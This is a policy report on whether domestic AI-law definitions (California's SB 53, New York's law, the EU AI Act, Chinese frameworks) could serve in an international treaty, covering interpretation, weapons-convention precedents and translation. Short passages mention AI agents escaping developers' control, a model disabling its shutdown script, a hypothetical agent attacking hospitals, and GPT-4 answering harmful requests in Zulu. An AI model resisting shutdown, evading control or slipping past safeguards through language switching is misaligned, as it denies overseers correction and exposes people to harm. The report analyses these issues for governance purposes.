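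The remedies Bonta wants are a simpler explanation for his choice of laws than a failure of SB 53's definitions when they were first needed. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. The act may still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes. Some of the allegations resemble SB 53's prohibitions, including the claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its internal policies.

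OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta had said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). No court has yet ruled on the claims. The European Commission does not appear to have announced any fine against a provider of a general-purpose model since its powers began in August.

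The complaint also uses "loss of control" much more broadly than SB 53's reporting rule does. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI admitted losing control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Under the act's loss-of-control category, an episode counts only if it killed or injured someone.

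## Whether the definitions would work as treaty text

If California's attorney general and OpenAI disagree about the meaning of SB 53, a judge can settle it, and legislators who dislike the ruling can amend the act. States that disagree about a treaty often have no court that can rule on the dispute, and they can usually change the text only with one another's consent. They also have more reason than a company to read a definition narrowly, because a broad reading could make them give up a military advantage, while a company would risk a fine.

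### How states interpret a treaty

To interpret a treaty, international lawyers start with the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* (2017) reproduces the main rule, which is to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their "ordinary meaning" in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes. Readers must also consider any later agreement between the parties about what the text means.

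Article 32, reproduced in Villiger's *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2009), lets interpreters use the negotiating record to confirm that reading. They can use the record to determine the meaning only if the first rule leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or produces a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Article 33 covers treaties in several languages. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but lawyers regard these rules as customary international law, as the law firm Aceris Law notes, so the rules still apply to the United States.

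These rules would change some of the arguments about the American definition. A lawyer in California can argue that the agent's attacks on one hospital a week for twenty weeks were not a "single incident", because the legislature deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct". That argument would be much weaker if diplomats copied the final wording into a treaty, because California's deletion would not be part of the treaty's negotiating record. One government would rely on the ordinary meaning of "single" and another on the treaty's purpose of preventing mass deaths, and both readings would be proper under Article 31.

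The International Court of Justice can settle such a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States, China and Russia have not accepted it in general, so a treaty would need its own clause sending disputes there. Without one, each government mostly interprets the text for itself. For example, the UN Convention against Torture and the American statute that implements it both use the term "severe" pain. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers concluded that physical pain was severe only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the advice two years later, but no international court had ordered it to.

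A court can make an undefined term workable. The international whaling convention lets states kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" without defining research. Australia sued Japan over its Antarctic whaling programme, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme's design did not fit its stated scientific aims. The next year Japan stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life, and in 2019 it left the convention.

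### The definition, element by element

The table shows how the main parts of the domestic definitions would fare if negotiators copied them into a treaty.

| Element | Does it carry over? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Yes | The records belong to developers in another country |
| "Most advanced" models (EU) | Poorly | States may keep their best models secret |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Mostly | "Serious injury" has no definition |
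| More than $1 billion in damage | Mostly | Inflation and exchange rates |
| "Foreseeable and material" risk | Poorly | The words come from American liability law |
| Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Poorly | Someone has to choose whose criminal law applies |
| "Cyberattack" | Not as written | The acts do not define it |
| More than $500 million in revenue | No | Governments do not have revenue in this sense |

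The compute threshold is the easiest part to copy into a treaty, but a foreign government would struggle to check compliance with it. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 operations and one government declared a run of 8 × 10^25. A rival counts the chips and estimates 1.2 × 10^26, but its estimate could be off by a factor of two. The true figure could then be anywhere from 6 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26, so the rival cannot show that the declaration is false. A state attorney general can subpoena the developer's logs, but a foreign government would need inspectors with access to them, and those inspectors might also learn how the company trains its models.

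The EU's comparison with the "most advanced" models would be worse, because it assumes that regulators know which models those are. If an intelligence agency had secretly trained the world's most capable model, other governments would be comparing their models with the wrong one.

The harm thresholds are easier to fix, and aviation law has useful precedents. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which covers air accident investigations, an injury is serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within a week of the injury. The 200 people who spent one night in hospital after a chlorine attack would not meet that test. They might still count if their lungs were damaged, because the definition also includes injury to any internal organ.

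The 1999 Montreal Convention on airlines sets its liability limits in Special Drawing Rights, a unit the International Monetary Fund bases on five currencies. Officials review the limits every five years and raise them if inflation has been high enough. The amount an airline must cover for a passenger's death or injury without proof of fault has risen from 100,000 units to 151,880. Negotiators could use the same method to keep inflation from eroding a billion-dollar threshold.

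"Foreseeable and material" is harder to replace. American courts have many earlier cases on what is foreseeable, but a treaty body would have none about governments and AI models. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, dealt with a similar problem in its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm. They define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Under that definition, a one-in-ten chance of helping to kill 51 people and a one-in-10,000 chance of helping to kill a million could both count, whereas the word "material" leaves unclear whether they would. But the commission gave no figures for "high", "low" or "disastrous", and states have not turned the articles into a treaty.

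The list of crimes would be hard to use in a treaty because American states define "murder" through their own criminal law. Treaty drafters usually describe the conduct instead. The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024, describes acts such as entering a computer system without permission and damaging the data in it. Negotiators could replace "cyberattack" with this wording, which governments have already discussed at length. They would still have to adapt it, since those offences require intent and an AI agent might cause the damage by mistake.

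"Murder" would also be hard to apply in wartime. A human pilot who killed 60 enemy soldiers would normally not be a murderer, because the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. If an autonomous drone did the same, its status under a treaty that kept the word would depend on whether the strike was lawful, which the two sides in a war rarely agree on. The 1949 Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined, list the "wilful killing" of protected people, such as prisoners, as a grave breach. That phrase would be a better starting point than any one country's law of murder, though "wilful" is also hard to apply to a machine.

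There is no obvious way to fix the revenue test. A defence ministry has a budget but almost no revenue. State-owned companies do have revenue, but the American acts also count their affiliates' revenue. If a government controls both a small AI laboratory and the national oil company, the laboratory would arguably be a large frontier developer even with no revenue of its own. Negotiators would probably do best to drop the test.

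### Leaving governments out

The largest gap is in who the definitions apply to. Treaties bind states, but lawmakers wrote these definitions for companies and left out most of what governments do with AI.

All three American states exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". New York's exclusion is broader because its law limits "person" to individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization", according to the New York State Senate's text. Under that law, a frontier developer has to be a person, and a catastrophic risk has to come from a frontier developer's activities. If the US Army trained a model with 10^27 operations and left it on an unguarded server in Albany, the model would be a frontier model, but the army's storage of it would not count as a catastrophic risk, however dangerous the model was. The New York law also exempts the state's own AI computing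 consortium, Empire AI.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. A company that sells one system to both an army and hospitals still has to comply for the system's use in hospitals. China's interim measures on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public, so they also exclude an army's internal systems.

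Lawmakers made these exclusions for reasons that have little to do with definitions. American states have very limited power to regulate the federal government, and the EU's founding treaties leave national security to its member states. Because legislators did not try to define dangerous military AI, the domestic laws provide no evidence about whether it can be defined.

Negotiators could not close the gap just by deleting the exclusions. Without them, "expert-level assistance" with a nuclear weapon would cover an American weapons laboratory's use of a frontier model to work on a warhead. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would all want such work exempted. Hacking by intelligence agencies would lead to a similar dispute, although the current definition already leaves out hacking in which an agency's staff are closely involved.

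Changing "the federal government" to "a State Party" would not make the exclusion workable either. If "lawful" meant lawful under that state's own law, a government could exempt any project by legalising it. If it meant lawful under international law, readers would have to know what the treaty prohibited before they could tell what it covered.

### How two treaties define forbidden weapons

Negotiators have already had to define things that have both peaceful and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both define the weapons they ban by purpose, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention includes a list of specific substances.

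The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the Convention uses a "general purpose criterion", under which intended use can make a chemical a weapon. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine, but filling a shell with it is illegal. Article II counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes, which include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

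An annex lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and let inspectors check. The schedules do not limit the ban. States deciding whether a chemical belongs in Schedule 1, the strictest list, are to consider whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon, or whether it otherwise poses a high risk, according to the guidelines in OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals with Functional Group Table* (2019).

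This arrangement proved useful after attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent, to try to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018. Novichok agents were not on the schedules, but the general definition already made it illegal to use one as a weapon. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed listing them. Russia objected until other states accepted its proposal to add further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. States approved both proposals in November 2019.

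The changes bound every party 180 days after formal notification, and no government had to ratify them (OPCW, 2019). They took effect on 7 June 2020, about 27 months after the attack (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

Changing what the convention permits is much harder. In 2002 Russian special forces pumped a sedative gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and 125 people died from its effects. In 2021 the parties decided that the convention does not allow this kind of law enforcement (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The vote was 85 to 10, with China and Russia against (Arms Control Association, *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*). In the whaling case, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreed interpretation of the whaling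 convention. Russia could make the same argument about the 2021 decision.

The Biological Weapons Convention is much shorter. Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological (Biological)... Weapons*, a legal introduction from January 2021, notes that the treaty contains no comprehensive definition. It bans biological agents and toxins unless peaceful purposes, such as protection or disease prevention, justify their type and quantity. It has no schedules and does not define "peaceful purposes". Even so, 183 states had joined by the time he wrote, and they had never amended the text.

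The parties instead clarify the convention's text at review conferences. The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention* describes a running document of the understandings they have reached there. For example, several conferences have confirmed that using a biological weapon breaks the convention, although its main article lists only developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining such weapons.

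Enforcement has been much weaker. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. That programme was illegal under any reading of the convention, so a more precise definition would not have stopped it. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. When Russia first used this procedure in 2022, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, Russia and China voted for an investigation, three members voted against and ten abstained. The United States described the laboratories' work as peaceful, and the convention provides no agreed way to check.

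### Two sample clauses

A drafter could turn the American definition of catastrophic risk into either kind of treaty text. The following clause copies the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention:

> 1. A "prohibited model" is an AI model that can give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or can carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, on a scale that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The term does not include a model that a Party intends for permitted purposes, as long as the model's safeguards and users are consistent with those purposes.
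>
> 2. Permitted purposes are research, medicine, commerce and other peaceful activities, and protection against such weapons and attacks.
>
> 3. The Schedule lists the models that Parties must declare and open to inspection, starting with every model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Paragraph 1 also applies to models not on the Schedule.

This version keeps the casualty figure, the compute threshold and two of the three routes to catastrophe, and it covers armies. It drops the property threshold, the requirement of a single incident and the route for models that evade control. That route does not fit a test based on what a government intends. The terms "expert-level" and "meaningful" remain as vague as they were in California's law. The nuclear powers would also want to add their own weapons work to paragraph 2.

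The most serious loss is the test of quantity. A state that says it needs nerve agent to test gas masks can justify a few kilograms but not fifty tonnes, so inspectors can infer a lot about its purpose from the size of its stocks. AI models have no equivalent, because one copy is enough and anyone who has it can make more. The sample clause relies on safeguards and users instead, but these are much easier to change. An inspector could find a model with its filters on and only vaccine researchers using it, and the state could remove the filters the next day.

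A schedule of AI models would also be harder to maintain than a schedule of chemicals, because a developer can turn a listed model into an unlisted one with a little more training, while a molecule's structure is fixed. The sample therefore uses compute instead of model names. But if training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, it would increase 23- to 37-fold in 27 months, the time between the Skripal attack and the new chemical schedules.

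A clause based on the Biological Weapons Convention would be shorter:

> Each Party undertakes never in any circumstances to develop, acquire, keep or use an AI model, whatever its size or training method, that is able to assist in making weapons of mass destruction, to attack without human oversight or to evade human control, if that ability has no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes.

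This clause loses every number in the American definition. In return, it covers governments, needs no updating and includes small models that a compute threshold would miss. It works best for evading control, since hardly anyone has a peaceful use for a model that disobeys its operators. (Safety researchers sometimes train one deliberately to study it, which they could defend as protective.)

The clause works badly for weapons, because the knowledge that helps someone design a pathogen also helps them design a vaccine. A government could say that its model's abilities were for medicine, and this would often be true. Two honest experts could examine the same model and disagree about whether it broke the treaty. The clause therefore does not meet the second meaning of "definable", even though states might well agree to sign it.

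### What states have already agreed

Negotiators have one agreed definition to build on. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input ..." such as predictions, content or decisions that may influence physical or virtual environments (Council of Europe, 2024).

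California's definition of an AI model is almost the same, and so is the EU's definition of an AI system. The wording comes from the OECD, which revised its own definition in November 2023. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) gives harmonising terms around the world as one reason for choosing it. Lawmakers in the EU and California, and diplomats from dozens of countries, have therefore accepted roughly the same definition.

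They could accept this definition easily because it doesn't require them to agree on which AI systems are frontier models. It covers both a spam filter and the most capable model in the world, and the convention does not separate frontier models from other AI systems. According to the explanatory report, the drafters did not mean to give the term a universal meaning, and each party can specify it further in its own law without narrowing the scope.

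The duties are flexible too. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. If parties disagree about what the convention means, they have to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method, because the convention gives no court the power to decide. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

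The convention has the same gap as the domestic laws. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The drafters took the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. The convention also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would usually not cover a dangerous unreleased model on a laboratory's server. California's definition does cover risks from developing and storing such a model.

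The convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify it before the convention can enter into force, and the EU is not a member of the Council.

### How far the definitions transfer

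Because the domestic laws focus on companies, the case for reusing their definitions is strongest for a treaty that is also about companies. Companies train most of the known frontier models, so a treaty could require each government to apply a shared definition to the developers in its territory. The Biological Weapons Convention already works this way, since each party must prevent banned activities within its jurisdiction as well as avoid them itself. The EU has declared that it will apply the Council of Europe's convention to private companies through the AI Act, so at least one party plans to use a domestic law to carry out an AI treaty.

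Supporters can also fairly say that critics expect too much precision. Almost every state has joined the chemical and biological weapons conventions, even though applying them requires judging purpose case by case. The Council of Europe's explanatory report states that "democratic institutions", a phrase central to its convention, has no commonly agreed definition. A treaty definition can be useful even if it settles only the obvious cases, and existing international texts offer better replacements for several of the weakest terms in the American definition.

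The opposing case is that the domestic definitions work only because of the institutions around them. California's legislators could leave "serious injury" undefined because a court will eventually decide what it means, and they could accept vague wording because the penalty is small. Negotiators who copied the text would get the same vague wording without the court to interpret it, and probably with much more at stake. The chemical weapons schedules avoid some of this difficulty, but they depend on the OPCW's inspectors and on physical stocks that can be weighed.

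The definitions' exclusion of governments is an even harder problem. The United States and China worry about each other's armies and intelligence agencies at least as much as about each other's private developers. A treaty that left out armies and intelligence agencies could still make private developers safer, and the domestic definitions would be a reasonable first draft for it. For a treaty that limited what governments themselves may build, negotiators could take the numerical thresholds and the definition of an AI system from existing texts, but they would have to write the rest.

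## Translating the definitions between languages and legal systems

Negotiators would also have to write each definition in several languages. A United Nations treaty normally has six equally authoritative texts, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Officials in Beijing would apply the Chinese text and officials in Washington the English one, and few would check the other.

### Reading a treaty in several languages

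Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the authentic texts of a treaty have equal authority unless the parties agree that one of them prevails. Readers presume that a term means the same in each text. If the ordinary rules of interpretation do not remove a difference, readers adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

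The International Court of Justice applied this rule in *LaGrand* (2001). Arizona had sentenced two German brothers to death for murder, and American officials had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. Germany sued, and the court ordered the United States to do what it could to delay the second brother's execution until the court had ruled. Arizona executed him the same day. One question in the case was whether such orders bind states. The English text of the court's statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, but the French text has "doivent être prises", which means "must be taken". The court looked to the statute's purpose, which was to enable it to settle disputes. It concluded that its orders were binding, because it could hardly settle a dispute if one side could make the ruling pointless before the judges gave it.

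*Determining Indeterminacy*, an article from Columbia Law School, discusses *LaGrand* and argues that the rule's flexibility suits neutral judges much better than governments that disagree. *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties* finds a "vacuum of practical guidance" on when to compare the texts and how to reconcile them, and proposes a three-step method.

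When no court can settle a difference between two language versions of an agreement, the difference can last for decades. In the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations between the United States and China, the English text "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认 (chengren), which can also mean "recognises", a much larger concession. The State Department told the Senate that it considered the English text binding. The ambiguity probably helped both governments to agree, but similar ambiguity would be a flaw in a definition of which AI models a state may build.

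### The EU AI Act in English, French and German

The EU AI Act has 24 official language versions, all equally authentic, so it shows how well AI definitions translate. The English definitions in the table come from the European Commission's site, and the French wording comes from the Official Journal text on the Sénat's site. The German definitions come from a commentary by Ukrow (2025), in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, and the German wording of the manipulation ban comes from a paper by a Bavarian business association, vbw (2025).

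| | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most advanced abilities | "High-impact capabilities" | "Capacités à fort impact" | "Fähigkeiten mit hoher Wirkkraft" (highly potent capabilities) |
| Two of the interests at risk | "Safety, public security" | "La sûreté, la sécurité publique" | "Die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit" |
| What can spread "at scale" | Unclear | The risk | The effects on the market |
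| Manipulation ban: the change in behaviour | "Materially distorting" | "Altérer substantiellement" | "Wesentlich zu verändern" (substantially change) |
| Manipulation ban: the effect on people's judgement | "Appreciably impairing" | "Portant considérablement atteinte" (considerably impairing) | "Deutlich beeinträchtigt" (clearly impaired) |

"High-impact capabilities" translates well. The German label is slightly different, but all three texts define the term the same way, so a lawyer who finds the label odd can rely on the definition.

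The AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" differs in meaning between languages because of grammar. In English, it is unclear whether the risk or its effects must be able to spread across the value chain. The French participle is singular and agrees with "risque", so the risk must be able to spread. The German verb is plural and agrees with "Auswirkungen", so the effects on the EU market must be able to spread. Suppose thousands of companies build products on a model that helps people make nerve agents. The risk has spread to all those products, as the French text requires. But a company relying on the German text could argue that a nerve agent attack would harm the people in one station and have no effects that spread from business to business. A court would probably prefer the French reading because it fits the Act's purpose better.

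The English wording of the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation closely follows a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices. Both refer to "appreciably" impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The directive's French and German versions use "sensiblement" and "spürbar", which both mean roughly "noticeably", but the AI Act uses "considérablement" and "deutlich", which suggest a larger effect. A lawyer reading the English text would see a familiar test with twenty years of case law, while one reading the French might see a new test that is harder to meet.

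The German text also uses "wesentlich" to translate both "materially" in the ban and "substantial" in the Act's definition of a "substantial modification" to an AI system. English-speaking lawyers tend to assume that drafters who change the word mean to change the meaning, but someone reading the German sees the same word in both places and has no reason to infer a difference.

Comparing the language versions does not clarify a vague word that was translated literally. Lawyers already disagree about what it means for a risk to be "specific" to the most advanced models. The French text uses "spécifique" and the German "spezifisch", so the same disagreement could arise in all three languages.

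### Mistakes in the official versions

EU officials have also had to correct plain mistakes. Between September 2025 and April 2026, they listed corrections to at least eleven of the 24 language versions.

The most serious error was in the German definition of a biometric categorisation system, a term the Act uses in one of its bans. These systems sort people by physical data such as images of their faces, and the ban covers sorting that infers things like race or religion. The English definition exempts a system that is "ancillary to another commercial service" and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The German version omitted the word "nicht" (not), so it covered only the systems that the English version exempts. Read literally, it did not cover a product built solely to infer people's religion from their faces, but could cover the face filter in a shopping app.

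The ban had applied for more than seven months when the correction appeared in the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025). The correction became official that October, when the Official Journal of the European Union published it as *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). Even before then, a German court would probably have noticed the mistake, because the EU's Court of Justice has told national courts since *CILFIT* (1982) to compare language versions.

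The same document changed how the Irish, Slovak and Swedish versions print the compute threshold. The Slovak and Swedish texts seem to have printed 10^25 as 1025. A laptop can perform 1,025 operations in about a billionth of a second, so any modern AI model would have exceeded the threshold. Readers would have recognized this as a mistake. Mistakes in numbers are often obvious, which is an advantage of using them in definitions.

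Mistakes in wording are harder to spot. The Hungarian version called a serious incident a "súlyos váratlan esemény", a serious *unexpected* event, so a developer that had predicted its model's failure could have argued that it had nothing to report. The Council of the European Union replaced the phrase with the Hungarian for "serious incident". In the Slovene version, the criteria for designating a model referred to something like "highly efficient capabilities" instead of using the defined term for high-impact capabilities. The Council corrected this in December 2025, but another item in the same document reprinted a sentence containing the old phrase. The Czech version told users, instead of providers, to keep the logs of high-risk systems; the Council listed a correction in March 2026. Its April 2026 list dealt only with numbering in the Spanish and Dutch versions.

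The Council classed all of these as "obvious errors" and gave member states a few days to comment. The corrections did not change the differences over what spreads or how much manipulation is too much, which are not obvious errors. Parties to a treaty can correct mistakes in a similar way under Article 79 of the Vienna Convention, but any of them can object, and a government that liked a mistranslation would have a reason to deny it was a mistake.

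### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which is about accidents, from security, which is about attackers. The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) covers both. It is the "safety" in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and also part of 网络安全, the "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to announce a change of priorities, but both names naturally translate into the same Chinese name.

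The Chinese word 安全 also covers more than the two English words usually do in discussions of AI. Chinese regulators treat banned political content as a matter of 安全, and they test for it in their security assessments of chatbots. If a treaty required states to ensure the "safety" of frontier models, and the Chinese text used 安全 without defining it, Chinese officials could reasonably say that censoring a model's answers was part of complying, but Western governments would not think they had agreed to that.

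German has a milder form of the same problem, since "Sicherheit" means both safety and security. The German version of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on connected products, used to refer to users' "Gesundheit, Sicherheit oder Sicherheit", or "health, safety or safety". *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2847* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) deleted the repetition. French has two words, but their meanings swap between industries. "Sûreté" means safety in a nuclear power station and security at an airport.

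In Chinese, the International Atomic Energy Agency distinguishes nuclear safety (核安全) from nuclear security (核安保, he anbao), which includes protection against theft and sabotage. AI negotiators could borrow 安保, but they would have to define it because it is not the usual word in Chinese AI policy. UN translators took a different approach to the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In the Chinese title, they translated "safe" as 安全 and "secure" as 可靠, which means "reliable".

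### Whose control?

The Chinese term for "loss of control" is 失控 (shikong), an everyday word also used for a skidding car or a lost temper. It does not specify who has lost control of what, and TC260 uses it for both faulty warehouse robots and misbehaving agents. The English phrase is almost as vague, so the two sides could read California's wording differently even if it were translated perfectly into Chinese.

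"Control" also has a political meaning in Chinese technology policy. Officials often call for technology that is 自主可控, roughly "independent and controllable", meaning that foreigners cannot cut off the supply. Sheehan and Singer write that TC260's 2025 framework reflects a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". An American negotiator who wanted to keep AI under human control would mainly mean control by its developers and users, and might not want a text that gave governments the right to control every model.

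A treaty could avoid most of this by describing events. The verbs in the EU's Code of Practice ("direct, modify, or shut down") have plain Chinese equivalents. TC260's examples, such as a model that disables its shutdown script, would translate just as easily. Negotiators would still have to specify whose instructions count.

### "Frontier" in Chinese

The usual Chinese translation of "frontier AI" is 前沿人工智能 (qianyan rengong zhineng). Chinese signatories of international statements use it, as do the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in the title of their voluntary framework. But 前沿 is normally a term of praise. China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 listed AI among the "frontier" fields of science that the country should pursue, alongside quantum information and brain science. In that sense the whole field, including small models, is at the frontier.

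A Chinese official might also translate "frontier model" as 大模型 ("large model"), a far more common term in Chinese rules. TC260's glossary starts that category at around 100 million parameters, so this translation would include thousands of models that no American law covers. The treaty could easily prevent this by defining a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, because the ordinary meaning of the label would then hardly matter.

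### Words that China and the West already share

The two sides have agreed on a good deal of vocabulary. China-US Focus notes that China, the United States and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. The signatories described frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", which is almost the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. They also warned of "catastrophic" harm but did not quantify it. "Today" could mean whenever someone reads the text, or it could mean November 2023, in which case a great many ordinary models now count as frontier AI.

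ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary from 2022, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a human or another outside agent intervene in its operation. China published its own national standard for AI terms the same year, with English equivalents. Engineers in China and elsewhere can therefore discuss what it means to intervene in a system, but the standards do not specify how quickly someone must be able to intervene or how often an attempt may fail.

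Scientists have had the same difficulty. Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, published a list of red lines after meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They agreed that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or "unduly" increase its own power. They relied on these imprecise adverbs even though they trusted one another and had no national position to defend.

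The most careful work on shared vocabulary has each side write its own definitions. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. According to Brookings, American and Chinese experts write parallel glossaries so that each side knows exactly what the other means. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the organisers' plan to publish the glossary in instalments. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the two teams exchanged 20 terms about AI risk and then each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the exercise was "about understanding why we define things differently".

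That is probably the right order of work, and governments now have an official use for it. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Diplomats would begin with a list of the words that mislead them, because nobody has written any agreed tests.

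### What an English–Chinese treaty would have to specify

The table takes terms from the American state laws and gives a likely Chinese rendering of each.

| English | Likely Chinese | What the treaty would have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | 超过10^26次运算 | Which operations count |
| More than 50 people | 超过50人 | Nothing more |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | 化学、生物、放射性或核武器 | Very little |
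| "Serious injury" | 重伤 | Whose medical standard applies |
| "Expert-level" | 专家级 | Which expert, and what test |
| "Materially contribute" | 重大 (major) or 实质性 (substantive) | How large the contribution must be |
| "Meaningful human oversight" | 有意义的人类监督 | Who must be able to do what, and when |

Numbers can be translated almost exactly, but translators have to be careful. A common Chinese way to write "more than 50 people" is 50人以上, but in Chinese law 以上 includes the number itself, so exactly 50 deaths would meet the threshold. The names of weapons also translate reliably, because China and the United States have both joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which have authentic texts in Chinese and English.

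"Serious injury" becomes more precise when translated into Chinese. California left the term undefined, but the Chinese translation, 重伤, is a category in Chinese criminal law, and forensic doctors apply it using a detailed national standard that grades injuries to each part of the body. A Chinese official would naturally use that standard, while an American official would have nothing comparable. The two could count different numbers of serious injuries from the same attack, even though the translation was correct.

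"Expert-level" has the opposite result. The Chinese is simple and just as vague as the English.

A translator of "material" may have to choose between "substantive" and "major", a decision the legislature avoided. A chatbot that saved a chemist two weeks on a nerve agent might have made a substantive contribution, but surely not a major one. The Chinese text of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses 重大 ("major") for "material" in "material breach". The drafters also defined the phrase, largely as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, so readers do not have to depend on the adjective.

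"Meaningful" is the hardest word to translate, because the two governments have already disagreed about it. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, many states have called for "meaningful human control". China proposed in 2022 that a weapon should be unacceptable only if it had several features together, including no human control throughout its task and no way to stop it once it had started. By that standard, an operator with a stop button is in control even if he never looks at the screen, but most supporters of the English phrase would disagree. Both sides could therefore sign a treaty requiring human control, in two language versions that matched word for word, and still build different weapons.

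Negotiators could agree that one language version prevails if the texts differ, as China has done in many bilateral treaties by choosing English. This works when English is neither side's language, but China would be unlikely to accept English as the prevailing text in a treaty with the United States. Negotiators would do better to put the test itself in an annex, with the pass mark and worked examples in both languages.

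Even then they would have to specify the language of the test. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University found that GPT-4 refused almost every harmful request in English but answered about half of them in Zulu. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but inspectors who tested only in English could still pass a model that would fail in Chinese.
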